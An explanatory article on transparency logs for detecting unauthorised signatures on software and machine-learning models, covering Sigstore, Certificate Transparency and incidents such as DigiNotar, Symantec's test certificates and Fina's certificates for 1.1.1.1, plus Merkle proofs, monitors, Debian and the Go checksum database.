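# Sigstore-style transparency logs for detecting unauthorised signatures on software and machine-learning models

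## What a signature proves and what a public log adds

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can only add to, and that anyone can read and check for changed or removed entries. Engineers designed the first such logs in 2011 for the certificates that identify websites, and later adapted them to software releases. Sigstore, an open-source project started in 2021, keeps a public log of software signatures, and developers have since begun to sign machine-learning models the same way. A user can check whose name a digital signature carries, but not whether a thief signed in that name. If users' software also rejects every signature that is missing from the log, a thief must enter the signature in the log for it to be accepted, and the owner of the name can find it there.

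Suppose a team of three oceanographers publishes a free software package (a bundle of code that other programmers install) for reading tide-gauge records. The team also publishes a machine-learning model that forecasts water levels, distributed as a set of large files containing mostly the numbers it learned in training. A harbour authority downloads both from a public website. Nobody there has met the team, so the authority needs a way to tell the team's files from files that someone else has substituted.

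### Hashes, keys and names

The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, says that nobody should feasibly be able to find an input that gives a chosen output, or two different inputs that give the same output. If the harbour already knows the right hash of the forecasting model, it can hash its own download and compare the two. But it needs some way to know that the hash is right. The developer Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a hash can show that the bytes have not changed since somebody recorded it, but not that they were ever the right bytes.

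A digital signature ties the hash to a key. The team generates two mathematically related keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one. To sign a release, the team's software typically hashes the file and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can check that the three fit together, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that fits a different file.

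But a public key is just a long number, with no name attached. NIST points out that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. A certificate authority is the organisation that checks the applicant's claim to the name and signs the certificate. The harbour's software comes with the public keys of a few trusted authorities. It uses one of those keys to check the certificate, then uses the team's public key from the certificate to check the file.

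An identity provider is a service, such as Google or GitHub, that logs people and programs in and vouches for them to other services. It issues a short-lived statement that the holder controls a certain account or automated workflow. In the widely used OpenID Connect protocol, this statement is an OIDC token. Newer signing tools rely on these tokens so that developers don't have to guard a key for years. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) describes how the tool makes a fresh key pair, the user proves control of an account, the system issues a certificate that ties the new public key to the account, and the tool discards the private key after a single use. The team then has no long-term key for anyone to steal, but it still has an account that someone could take over.

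### Unauthorised signatures

An unauthorised signature verifies correctly, but the person or organisation it names did not intend to make it. It can come from a stolen signing key, a stolen account or OIDC token, or a compromised or dishonest issuer.

Suppose a team keeps its private key on the server that builds its releases, and an intruder gets into the server. Under the formal rules in *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025), a private key is compromised if it sat on a compromised host, and so is anything signed with that key, whether a piece of software or a further certificate. The intruder does not need to copy the key. In *Security Considerations for Code Signing*, a white paper from NIST and the National Security Agency, Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018) also list the case where an intruder or an insider gets malicious code signed through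 the organisation's own signing system.

With keyless tools, the thief targets the login. A phished password is enough, as is a token copied from an automated workflow before it expires. NIST's *Glossary* calls such tokens bearer assertions, meaning that whoever presents one can use it as proof of identity without further evidence. The thief generates a key pair and presents the team's token, and the certificate authority, following its rules, issues a genuine certificate that binds the thief's key to the team's name. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature guarantees that the signer logged in successfully under that identity at that time, but not that the signer should have been able to.

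An attack on an issuer leaves the team's own systems untouched. Someone who controls a certificate authority's signing key, or a corrupt employee there, can issue a certificate in the oceanographers' name. An authority that vets applicants carelessly can issue one to an impostor. A compromised identity provider can likewise issue tokens for accounts without their owners' involvement. According to Sigstore, a stolen account exposes only what that account is authorised to sign, while a compromised identity provider exposes everyone who logs in through it and a compromised certificate authority exposes every identity.

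A malicious copy of the forecasting model signed by any of these routes will pass every check the harbour's software makes. The file's hash matches the signed hash, and the signature matches the public key in the certificate. The certificate is signed by a trusted authority, its dates are in order, and it names the team. Each result is correct because the checks cover only the hash, the keys and the certificate, not whether the team wanted this copy signed.

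One ordinary check does help against misuse. Certificate authorities can revoke a certificate, announcing that nobody should trust it any longer, and careful software looks for such announcements. But someone has to discover the abuse first. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) studied signed Windows programs, where certificates stay trusted until someone proves them compromised. It found that authorities took an average of 171.4 days to revoke a compromised certificate after malware signed with it had appeared. Discovery depended on security companies coming across samples on machines around the world, and the researchers estimated that even a large antivirus vendor could see only about 36.5% of the compromised certificates. Those figures describe one ecosystem some years ago, but the cause of the delay is general. The harbour has the bad file but no reason to suspect it,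 while the team would immediately recognise the signature as false but has no way of seeing it. If the thief sends the file only to the harbour, the abuse may go undiscovered indefinitely.

### Putting the signature where its owner can see it

A transparency log combines the two halves of that knowledge. When the team releases a new version of its package, its release workflow is the signer. It signs the file and submits the signature to the log, along with the file's hash and the certificate or key that identifies the team. The log operator, perhaps a non-profit foundation, adds the entry and returns evidence that it did so, which the team ships with the file. The harbour's installation software is the verifier, and it checks this evidence in addition to making all the usual checks. The model goes through the same steps. Since the log needs only a hash of the file, a model of many gigabytes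 takes up no more room there than a small package, and its contents can stay private.

The team is the identity owner, the party whose name the signatures carry. Normally it is also the signer, but in an attack the thief signs under the team's name. A monitor is a program that reads every new entry in the log and alerts the team to unexpected ones under its name. The team can run the monitor itself or use a service.

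The last role is the witness, an independent party (such as a university computing centre) that monitors the log operator but does not evaluate the team's releases. The operator periodically publishes a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's size and of a single hash that depends on every entry. The witness checks that the new checkpoint extends the one it saw before, using Merkle proofs that require little computation, and then countersigns it.

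Suppose a thief gets hold of the team's token one night and signs an altered model that forecasts storm surges too low. The harbour's software will refuse the file without evidence of logging, so the thief submits the signature to the log. The operator accepts it because nothing about it is irregular. The next morning, the team finds an alert about a model release at 2:14 a.m. that nobody on the team made. Only the team could have known that the release wasn't theirs. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a guide that accompanies Google's open-source logging software, makes the same point about websites, where only a domain's owner can tell whether a certificate for it was authorised.

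### Four conditions for detection

That story went well because the harbour's software rejected unlogged signatures, the log could not hide or drop the entry, someone was watching for the team's name, and someone was ready to act on the alert. Sigsum, a project that builds a minimal log for signed hashes, calls a system secure if a monitor can discover every signed hash that an end-user would accept. That criterion covers the software and the log but not whether anyone is watching or ready to act, and those people are at least as likely to be missing.

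If verifiers accept unlogged signatures, the thief can skip the log and the team's monitor will not detect the signature. For this reason, *The Architecture of Accountability* (Blauzvern, 2026), a talk by one of Sigstore's core maintainers, makes it a rule that nobody should rely on a statement that lacks proof of inclusion. Sigsum's documentation argues that a log helps with honest mistakes and some attacks even without such enforcement, since anyone who finds a file on the team's website with no matching entry has reason to question it. But somebody has to compare the file with the log, and a file sent to a single victim will probably not be checked.

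The log operator may be dishonest, or an intruder may have taken over its servers. The operator could then show the harbour a log that contains the thief's entry and show the team's monitor another that lacks it, an attack known as a split view. Each version looks valid by itself. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for website certificates, says that a log can evade its auditing methods this way, so users must treat each log as a trusted third party. The harbour's software can guard against this by requiring countersignatures from several witnesses. The operator then needs the help of that many witnesses to pass off a private version of the log. Sigsum's designers assume an attacker who controls the signer's key, the distribution of the files and the log, and the whole system depends on the attacker not controlling too many witnesses.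 If this protection fails, the harbour accepts the file and the owner sees nothing, as though there were no log. The operator still risks exposure, because two conflicting checkpoints with its signature would prove misconduct if anyone compared them.

A log exposes the thief's signature only if someone is watching for entries under the team's name. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log*, by Trail of Bits, a security firm that worked on a monitor for Sigstore, warns that without monitoring the security benefits "are greatly reduced". According to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, anyone who checks a log's contents must download and inspect every entry at least once, even to find the few that matter to them. A team that learns of a break-in months later can still search an unwatched log to see what the thief signed and when, but the harbour will have been running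 the altered model all that time.

Finally, an alert reaches the team, not the harbour. The team has to shut the thief out of the account, warn its users, and persuade somebody with power over their software to block the file or the certificate. Trillian's guide calls somebody with this power the arbiter. For websites, the arbiter is the browser maker, which can stop trusting a certificate authority. The specification by Laurie and colleagues leaves the response to existing business arrangements and acknowledges that a certificate authority might refuse to revoke a certificate. Authorities can also make mistakes when they do revoke. Kim and colleagues found 62 certificates for which the authorities had set the wrong effective date of revocation, and as a result 402 pieces of signed malware remained valid. If nobody responds, or the response is faulty, users stay exposed to the attack even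 though the owner knows about it.

### Detection and prevention

Even with all four conditions met, the harbour in the example would have installed the altered model if it had downloaded the file before Wednesday morning. The log prevented neither the theft nor the signature, and the harbour's software accepted the file because the thief had logged it. Trillian's guide distinguishes two strategies. Under "Verify Before Use", a user waits until someone has confirmed a claim. Under "Trust But Verify", the user acts at once and someone else checks afterwards, which works only if others can find every claim that users rely on. Transparency logs support "Trust But Verify". The harbour could move some way towards "Verify Before Use" by holding each new release for two days to give the team time to object, but it would then get urgent repairs two days late and would still depend on the team to check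 the log.

The log also doesn't reveal that a file is bad if the team meant to sign it. If someone has slipped poisoned data into a model's training set and the team releases the model without knowing, the log entry is exactly what the team expects.

Detection may still deter some attackers. Möller writes in a poster on Sigsum that the system does not stop anyone from using a compromised key against users, and that it aims to detect such attacks, "which may also deter potential attackers". The effect presumably depends on what the thief wants. A thief who hopes to use a stolen key quietly for years loses a great deal when its first use becomes public, but one who needs a harbour to run a bad forecast on a single night may not care who finds out afterwards.

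## Certificate Transparency, the first public logs of certificates, from 2011

Public logging began with website certificates. When a browser opens an encrypted connection using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the website sends a certificate for its domain name, and the browser checks that a certificate authority it trusts has signed it. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any domain. Even if a domain's owner picks a careful authority, an intruder may still impersonate the site with a certificate from a careless one. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) therefore describes each root authority as a single point of failure.

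### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for ordinary websites and government services. An independent auditor inspected it every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), a report by the security firm Fox-IT, an intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the intrusion.

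It had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's subdomains. For weeks somebody used it to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran, most likely by corrupting the address records that direct a browser to the right server. The certificate's contents became public on 28 August, and Fox-IT's *Interim Report* dates its revocation to the following evening, seven weeks after the first false certificate was issued.

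Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates. It also counted 298,140 internet addresses that had received the false Google certificate, 95% of them in Iran, and estimated that about 300,000 users were affected. The count came from DigiNotar's revocation service, which recorded the address of each browser that checked whether the certificate was still valid. Fox-IT calls the figure a very rough approximation, since many people can share an address, one person can use several, and some old browsers never checked.

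The number of false certificates is uncertain because DigiNotar kept its issuance records on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted or altered some of those records. Fox-IT found serial numbers on several servers that did not appear in the official records. Suspicious entries might indicate abuse, but their absence did not rule it out. Nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, including the genuine ones. Google was even less able than DigiNotar to discover the false certificates, because it had no list of certificates issued in its name.

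Cloudflare, an internet company that runs certificate logs, credits the break-in with motivating Certificate Transparency in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Laurie (2012) set out the design in *Certificate Transparency*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. The finished specification, RFC 6962, followed in June 2013 under the same title. In it, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) propose that authorities submit new certificates to public logs, that browsers eventually refuse any that are not logged, and that domain owners check the logs for certificates they did not expect. An intruder who takes over an authority's servers can still issue false certificates, but can no longer erase the record of them.

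### Hashing a log into a tree

Moving the record to someone else's server does little good if they can edit it too. Laurie and colleagues therefore store the entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces a list of any length to a single hash. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, remains.

The specification uses SHA-256, a hash function whose output is always 32 bytes long. It has one rule for hashing entries (the leaves of the tree) and another for hashing the nodes above them. The symbol ‖ means that one string of bytes directly follows another.

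```
leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry)
node hash = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)
```

With eight entries, d0 to d7, the tree has eight leaf hashes, L0 to L7, and three levels above them. The digits in a node's name are the numbers of the entries it covers.

```
                    root
              /              \
         N0123                N4567
        /     \              /     \
     N01       N23        N45       N67
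    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   L0   L1   L2   L3    L4   L5   L6   L7
```

Without the single bytes 0x00 and 0x01 at the front, the root would be ambiguous. L0 and L1 written one after the other make a 64-byte string. If there were no prefixes, hashing that string as an entry would give N01, so the root would fit both the true list of eight certificates and a false list of four 64-byte strings. With the prefixes, the same 64 bytes have one hash as an entry and a different hash as a pair of hashes.

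Changing an entry changes its leaf hash and every hash above it, up to the root. Swapping two entries or dropping one also changes the root. In each checkpoint, the operator signs the root hash, the number of entries and the time.

The number of entries in a log is rarely a power of two. The rule for a list of n entries is to split it at the largest power of two smaller than n, then split each part the same way. Seven entries split into four and three, and the three into two and one. The number of entries therefore fixes the shape of the tree, so the operator cannot arrange it differently for different people.

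### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose the oceanographers' website certificate is entry d5, and the harbour's software has the certificate and a checkpoint for the eight-entry log. To check that the certificate is in the log, the software needs only three hashes from the operator: L4, N67 and N0123. It can compute the other hashes it needs, so it doesn't have to download the other seven entries and rebuild the tree.

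```
L5    = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ d5)
N45   = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ L4 ‖ L5)
N4567 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N45 ‖ N67)
root  = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N0123 ‖ N4567)
```

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the certificate is in the log. The three hashes are the inclusion proof, which RFC 6962 calls an audit path. They are the siblings of the nodes on the path from the leaf to the root, one for each level. The entry's position determines whether each sibling goes on the left or the right. The harbour doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the hashes, because the operator could only fake a proof for a certificate that isn't in the log by finding different inputs that give the same SHA-256 output, which nobody knows how to do.

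Doubling the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof takes four hashes for 16 entries, ten for 1,024 and about 30 for a billion (roughly 2³⁰). At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes. In *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured an average of 5.93 kilobytes per record in a sample of real log entries. At that size, a log of a billion certificates would fill about six terabytes.

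### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log now, but the operator might still remove it later and sign a new root for the altered list. To catch this, a monitor or witness keeps the last checkpoint it saw and asks for a consistency proof whenever a new checkpoint appears.

A monitor might have saved the root when the log had only its first four entries. That root is the hash N0123, because the tree of four entries is the left half of the tree of eight. When the operator publishes a root for eight entries, it also sends the monitor the hash N4567. The monitor computes SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N0123 ‖ N4567) with its saved copy of N0123 and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the log still contains the first four entries, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had altered d2, the left half of the new tree would have a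 different hash, and nobody could feasibly find a value of N4567 that made the monitor's result match the new root.

One hash is enough here only because four is a power of two, so the old tree is a complete subtree of the new one. When a log grows from six entries to eight, the proof needs three hashes: N0123, N45 and N67. The monitor first combines N0123 with N45, which must give the old root that it saved. It then combines N45 with N67, and N0123 with the result, which must give the new root. Since N0123 and N45 together cover all six old entries and appear in both calculations, the old entries must be the same in both trees. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the tree has levels, so the limit for the log of a billion entries is 31.

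Both proofs depend on everyone having the same checkpoint, which an operator can prevent by presenting a split view. Even with these proofs, a monitor must read every entry, because nobody can request a proof about a false certificate they have never heard of. Under RFC 6962, a monitor verifies the checkpoint's signature, downloads all the entries, and rebuilds the tree to confirm that it received exactly the list the operator signed. It then downloads the new entries each time the checkpoint changes.

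### A promise to log

Authorities issue certificates within seconds and don't want to wait for a log operator to add new entries to the tree and sign a root. So the operator answers each submission at once with a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. The SCT contains the time and the log's identity, and its signature also covers the certificate's contents, so nobody can reuse it for another certificate. Treitz puts the usual maximum at 24 hours, but *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost all operators merge new certificates within minutes.

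The website has to deliver the SCT to the browser, and the easiest place to put it is inside the certificate. But the log operator creates the SCT by signing the certificate's contents, so those contents must exist first. Authorities get around this by first signing a precertificate, which has the same contents plus a marker that makes ordinary software reject it. They submit it to several logs and include the resulting SCTs in the final certificate. Laurie and colleagues treat the precertificate as a binding statement of intent, so they consider signing one for the wrong party as serious as issuing the certificate itself.

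When the harbour's browser opens the oceanographers' website, it checks the signature on each SCT using the log's public key, which came with the browser. It doesn't contact the log or receive an inclusion proof. This keeps connections fast, but the browser accepts the operator's promise to log the certificate without checking whether the operator kept it. A dishonest operator could issue an SCT for a false certificate and never add the certificate to the log, so monitors wouldn't find it there.

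Anyone who has the SCT can check whether the log operator kept its promise by asking for an inclusion proof after the merge delay has passed. If the operator can't provide one, its signature on the SCT is evidence that it broke the promise. But Treitz found no browser that makes this request itself, partly because the request would tell the operator which websites the user visits. Chrome comes closest, because some of its users have agreed to send a random selection of SCTs to Google, which checks them against the logs.

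Treitz examined these arrangements with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol by someone who controls the network. He tested whether the evidence always identifies every guilty party and no innocent one. Plain Certificate Transparency passed only if the log operator was assumed to be honest. Chrome's auditing removed the need for that assumption, but gossip, a proposal under which participants exchange the checkpoints they have seen, did not. Laurie and colleagues had expected all users of the logs to gossip. Comparing checkpoints can expose two conflicting versions of a log, but it cannot reveal that the operator left the false certificate out of every version.

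### Browsers begin to insist

The intruder who breached DigiNotar in 2011 would have had no reason to submit anything to a log. RFC 6962 required browsers to reject certificates without a valid signed certificate timestamp (SCT), but a browser maker that had complied immediately would have cut its users off from most of the web. In *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, Sleevi, Muminović and colleagues (2019) write that browsers could not impose the rule on every site at once because they risked breaking many websites.

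Chrome first required logging on 1 January 2015, for Extended Validation certificates, which involve a more thorough check of the organisation behind the website. An unlogged certificate still worked but lost its special status in the browser. Li and colleagues date Chrome's requirement for all new certificates to 30 April 2018 and Apple's to 15 October that year. *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) announced the requirement for Firefox version 135 in February 2025, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) reports its extension to Android phones from version 145. All the browsers enforce the 2013 version of the protocol or something close to it. Treitz knows of no implementation of its 2021 successor.

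Li and colleagues counted about 4.7 million new records a day in 50 active logs between January and May 2018, and about 7.8 million a day from June. Many of these are duplicates, because browsers require each certificate to be in more than one log. Google's *Certificate Transparency* currently requires SCTs from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and from three for a longer-lived one. The logs must have at least two different operators, so one operator acting alone cannot keep a compliant certificate out of all the logs by breaking its promise to record it.

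The browser must also limit which logs it accepts SCTs from, since otherwise an intruder could set up a log, sign an SCT and publish nothing. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* admits only logs that have passed an application process. For some years Chrome also required one SCT to come from a log run by Google. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) replaced that requirement with the rule about different operators for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. This spread trust more widely, but monitors could no longer rely on Google's logs alone to find nearly all the certificates that Chrome would accept.

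If these rules had existed in 2011, Chrome would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's certificate unless it was logged, where Google could find it. A logged certificate might still have worked for a day or two, since an SCT only gives the domain owner, in the words of Laurie and colleagues, "some time to notice the misissue".

### Symantec's test certificates

Certificate logs revealed a large authority's misconduct before logging was compulsory for most certificates. On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a brand of the American security company Symantec, signed an Extended Validation precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, reported four days later that Google had found it in the logs. The certificate was valid for one day and was produced during an internal test at Symantec. Google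 saw no reason to think anyone had used it against users, and blocked its key in Chrome.

Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the knowledge of the domain owners, five organisations that included Google and the browser maker Opera. According to Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Google's staff found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec then did another audit and found 164 more certificates across 76 domains, as well as 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Mozilla says Symantec issued such test certificates from 2009 to 2015.

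The first discovery took at most four days, but by then the practice had gone on for about six years. Chrome had required logging only since January, and only for Extended Validation certificates. Sleevi argued that logging the other kinds would have given much more insight into the problem and might have revealed it sooner. Google therefore ordered Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, and said that Chrome might show users warnings for any that did not comply.

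Google, however, was unusually well equipped to detect the false certificate and respond. It owned the domain, ran one of the logs that recorded the precertificate, knew the system well enough to search it, and could punish the authority through its browser. A small organisation that found a false certificate in its name would have had to persuade a company like Google to act.

### How much monitors miss

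Most domain owners cannot read the logs themselves. Li and colleagues calculated that in 2018 even the smallest useful set of logs grew by about 28 gigabytes a day. Owners rely instead on third-party monitors, which download the logs and let people search for their own domains. If a monitor overlooks a false certificate, the owner will not learn of it, even though the certificate is in the log and browsers accept it.

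To find out how often this happens, Li and colleagues searched five monitors in October 2018 for certificates belonging to the thousand most popular websites, and in January 2019 for those of 5,000 less popular ones. No complete list of certificates existed, so they compared each monitor's results with the combined results of all five. For the most popular sites, the search service Censys missed the fewest certificates, at 12.6%. The free service crt.sh missed 14.4%, Facebook's monitor 34.0%, the commercial service SSLMate 47.1% and Google's monitor 52.3%. The real shares may be higher, since the combined results exclude any certificate that all five missed.

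Monitors missed a much smaller share of certificates for less popular sites. Among sites ranked between 500,000 and one million, the share missing ranged from 0.2% at Censys to 6.7% at Google. This fits the pattern among popular sites, where the problem was concentrated in domains with many certificates. A good monitor was far less likely to miss certificates for a team like the oceanographers, who had only a handful, than for a large company.

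SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer, rejected the findings about its service. When Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked a mailing list whether anyone had a remedy, Ayer answered that the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results, used an undocumented experimental address, and counted precertificates as missing when SSLMate had deliberately returned the matching final certificate instead. He said they could not name one properly logged certificate that the service had really missed. He acknowledged that their paper took some of this feedback into account, but said its method of matching precertificates to certificates was still faulty. Another participant, Matt Palmer, thought a customer who wants a complete list should pay a monitor that guarantees one by contract.

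Ayer has a commercial interest in the matter, but the follow-up study by Sun and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first, partly supports his criticism. They queried six monitors about nearly 4,000 domains every day for 52 days in early 2020 and collected 964,050 different certificates. Every monitor failed to return some of these at some point, with the share ranging from 8.4% to 65.7% depending on the monitor. But SSLMate and crt.sh each returned every certificate at some point during the trial. All of crt.sh's omissions were delays. In about four-fifths of SSLMate's omissions, the service had returned an error message, so a customer would at least have known the list was incomplete.

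Other monitors had more serious faults. Facebook's monitor never returned 384,560 of the certificates, and one run by the certificate authority Entrust never returned 517,837. Sun and colleagues identified 14 problems in all. Facebook's monitor lost certificates at the breaks between pages of results. Entrust's monitor stopped at 5,000 results and treated capital and small letters as different, although domain names are not case-sensitive. An intruder could have requested a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which browsers would treat as Facebook's but which a search for the usual spelling on Entrust's monitor would not find.

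Delay also matters, because a false certificate can do harm within a night. Of the newly issued certificates that the monitors eventually returned, nearly all appeared within two days at Google's monitor and SSLMate, six days at crt.sh and 15 days at Censys. Entrust's monitor took 34 days to return 99% of them, and some took 51 days. These measurements are from 2020, and the services have changed since then (Sun and colleagues list Google's search service as suspended). They still suggest that monitors cause most of the delay between the issue of a false certificate and an alert, since the logs took only minutes.

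### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs logs and a monitor that warns its customers about unexpected certificates, so it was better prepared than almost anyone to notice a false certificate in its own name. It also runs a free public service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up websites' numerical addresses for millions of devices. Some of these devices encrypt their requests and check a certificate issued for 1.1.1.1 itself.

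Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said that it had meant to test its systems and that someone had entered the addresses incorrectly. It revoked five within about half an hour of issuing each one. Others stayed valid for weeks, and one for more than three months. All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare noticed none of them for over eighteen months.

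Cloudflare gives three reasons for the delay. Its monitoring system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Even with those alerts, Cloudflare lacked filters good enough to separate suspicious certificates from the huge number it obtains legitimately, and there were too many for staff to check by hand. It had also not switched on alerts for all of its domains, because they were so noisy. To monitor its certificates, a large organisation needs an accurate list of those it intended to issue, and even Cloudflare did not have a working one.

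Outsiders eventually found the certificates. A post about them appeared on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, two people reported the problem through Cloudflare's security reporting programme, but staff misjudged both reports. A message to a public mailing list about Certificate Transparency reached the right team on the morning of 3 September. That evening Microsoft told Cloudflare that it was blocking the certificates, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

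Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed a way to intercept the traffic and a private key, which Fina said had never left its control and no longer existed. The victim's device would also have had to trust Fina. Microsoft included Fina in its standard list of trusted authorities, but Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not.

Cloudflare still calls the detection "a lucky one". Browsers require SCTs, but a certificate for 1.1.1.1 is useful against programs that look up addresses, and most of those do not require SCTs. An attacker with Fina's key could have left the certificates out of the logs, and the programs that don't require SCTs would have accepted them. Cloudflare says it is now working to extend the requirement beyond browsers.

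Once someone had raised the alarm, the logs did make it easy to find out what had happened. Cloudflare had a list of nine certificates within 15 minutes of declaring an incident, and soon had all twelve. It then searched the logs for every other name it owns and found no more unauthorised certificates. By contrast, Fox-IT had examined disk images from 265 systems at DigiNotar and still could not say how many false certificates there were.

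## Logs for software releases before Sigstore, 2017–2021

Certificate logs let the owner of a domain name find certificates that someone else obtained for it. A log of software releases can also show whether one user received a different file than everyone else did. Engineers call this use of logs binary transparency, after the compiled programs, or binaries, that most users install.

An attacker with the oceanographers' signing key might make an altered copy of their package just for the harbour. If the harbour's software refuses unlogged releases, the altered copy's hash has to appear in the public log, next to the genuine one. Sigsum's *System Transparency Logging*, an early design from around 2021, compares this kind of attack to the San Bernardino case, in which the FBI wanted Apple to sign special software for a single phone.

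### A log for Debian's packages

Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, designed a transparency log for Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Debian's maintainers sign source code and upload it to a central server, the archive. The archive compiles the code into packages, lists the packages' hashes in index files, and signs a release file that contains the hashes of the indexes. Users' computers rely mainly on the archive's signature, so anyone who controls the archive can sign a second release file and give it to one victim.

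Under the proposal, the archive also submits the release file, the indexes and all the source code to a log. Debian's package manager, APT, accepts a release file only with proof that the log contains it and has only grown since APT last checked. Monitors then recompile every changed package in each new release from the logged source code and compare the result with the archive's version. This comparison works only if the same source always compiles to the same bytes (a reproducible build). A mismatch means the archive is to blame. When a backdoor is in the source code itself, the signature on that code identifies the maintainer who uploaded it.

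Hof and Carle also found a way to hide a backdoor while following all these rules, which they call the hidden version attack. The archive and a dishonest maintainer prepare a malicious version 1.2.1 and a clean version 1.3.0, and log both. The archive offers 1.2.1 to the victim and, immediately afterwards, 1.3.0 to everyone else. The version numbers increase as required and every hash is in the log, but few people besides the victim ever see the malicious version. An honest maintainer would notice the extra release, but this one is complicit.

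The proposed defence is to set a minimum time between updates, or to have monitors raise an alarm when two versions of a package appear in quick succession. A minimum time would force the archive either to let other users install the malicious version too or to leave them without an update until the clean version came out. After an alarm, investigators can compare the logged source code of the two versions.

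To test the system, Hof and Carle replayed 3,010 Debian releases from April 2015 to June 2017. The log had about 270,000 entries. Its tree took up 443 megabytes and the source code 396 gigabytes, but each user's computer downloaded only a few kilobytes of proofs per update. False alarms were a bigger problem. Only 1,717 releases passed the check that every changed package had a new version number, so a monitor would have raised an alert on about 43% of releases. At any time, several hundred packages had no matching source code. Hof and Carle concluded that Debian would need a stricter release process before such irregularities could serve as security alerts. Cloudflare later had similar trouble telling false certificates from its own.

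### The Go checksum database

Go is a programming language developed at Google. Its users share code in packages called modules, which the go command can fetch from wherever the author keeps them, often the code-hosting site GitHub. The command records each module's hash in a project file called go.sum and rejects any later copy of the same version with a different hash. But it had nothing to compare the first download against, so it accepted it unchecked (Hockman, 2019, *Module Mirror and Checksum Database Launched*).

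Cox and Valsorda (2019) proposed a public log of these hashes, the Go checksum database. Google launched it in August 2019, and the go command has used it by default since version 1.13. If the oceanographers' package were a Go module, the record for one version would contain two lines, shown here in simplified form:

```
oceans.example/tides v1.4.0          hash of the source code
oceans.example/tides v1.4.0/go.mod   hash of the list of dependencies
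```

When a programmer at the harbour adds the module to a project for the first time, the check works as follows.

1. The go command downloads version 1.4.0 and hashes it.
2. It asks the database for the record of that version. If there isn't one, the database's server fetches the module itself, hashes it and adds a record to the log.
3. The server returns the record and a checkpoint. The go command downloads the parts of the hash tree it needs and checks that the log contains the record and extends the last checkpoint the command saved.
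4. The command compares the hash in the record with the hash of its own download. If they match, it adds the lines to go.sum. If they differ, or the database cannot supply a record, it stops with an error.

Unlike a browser, the go command itself checks that the record is in the log, and these checks reveal to the server which modules people use. Cox and Valsorda limited this loss of privacy by having the command contact the database only for new or updated modules and letting it send requests through a proxy, an intermediate server that another organisation can run.

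The saved checkpoint makes a split view risky for Google or an intruder on its servers. Once they had shown the harbour a false log, they would have to keep showing the harbour that log and never show it to anyone else. Otherwise the go command would find two inconsistent checkpoints, both signed by the server, and stop.

These protections failed in some cases because of a programming error. The Go project's *Malicious module proxy can bypass checksum database in cmd/go* (2026) reports that the go command accepted a module when the database's reply contained no entry for it. A malicious proxy could therefore serve altered code with an empty reply or a genuine record for an unrelated module, although it could not forge a record. The flaw affected people who used an untrusted proxy or database, and the developers fixed it in Go 1.25.10 and 1.26.3.

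Even when it works perfectly, the check only confirms that a user has the same code as everyone else, which is how Cox and Valsorda define the correct code for a version. The database records one hash per version, but not who published that version. If a thief breaks into the oceanographers' GitHub account and tries to change version 1.4.0, the database will expose the change. But the thief can publish a malicious version 1.4.1, and the harbour's go command will accept it because its hash matches the record.

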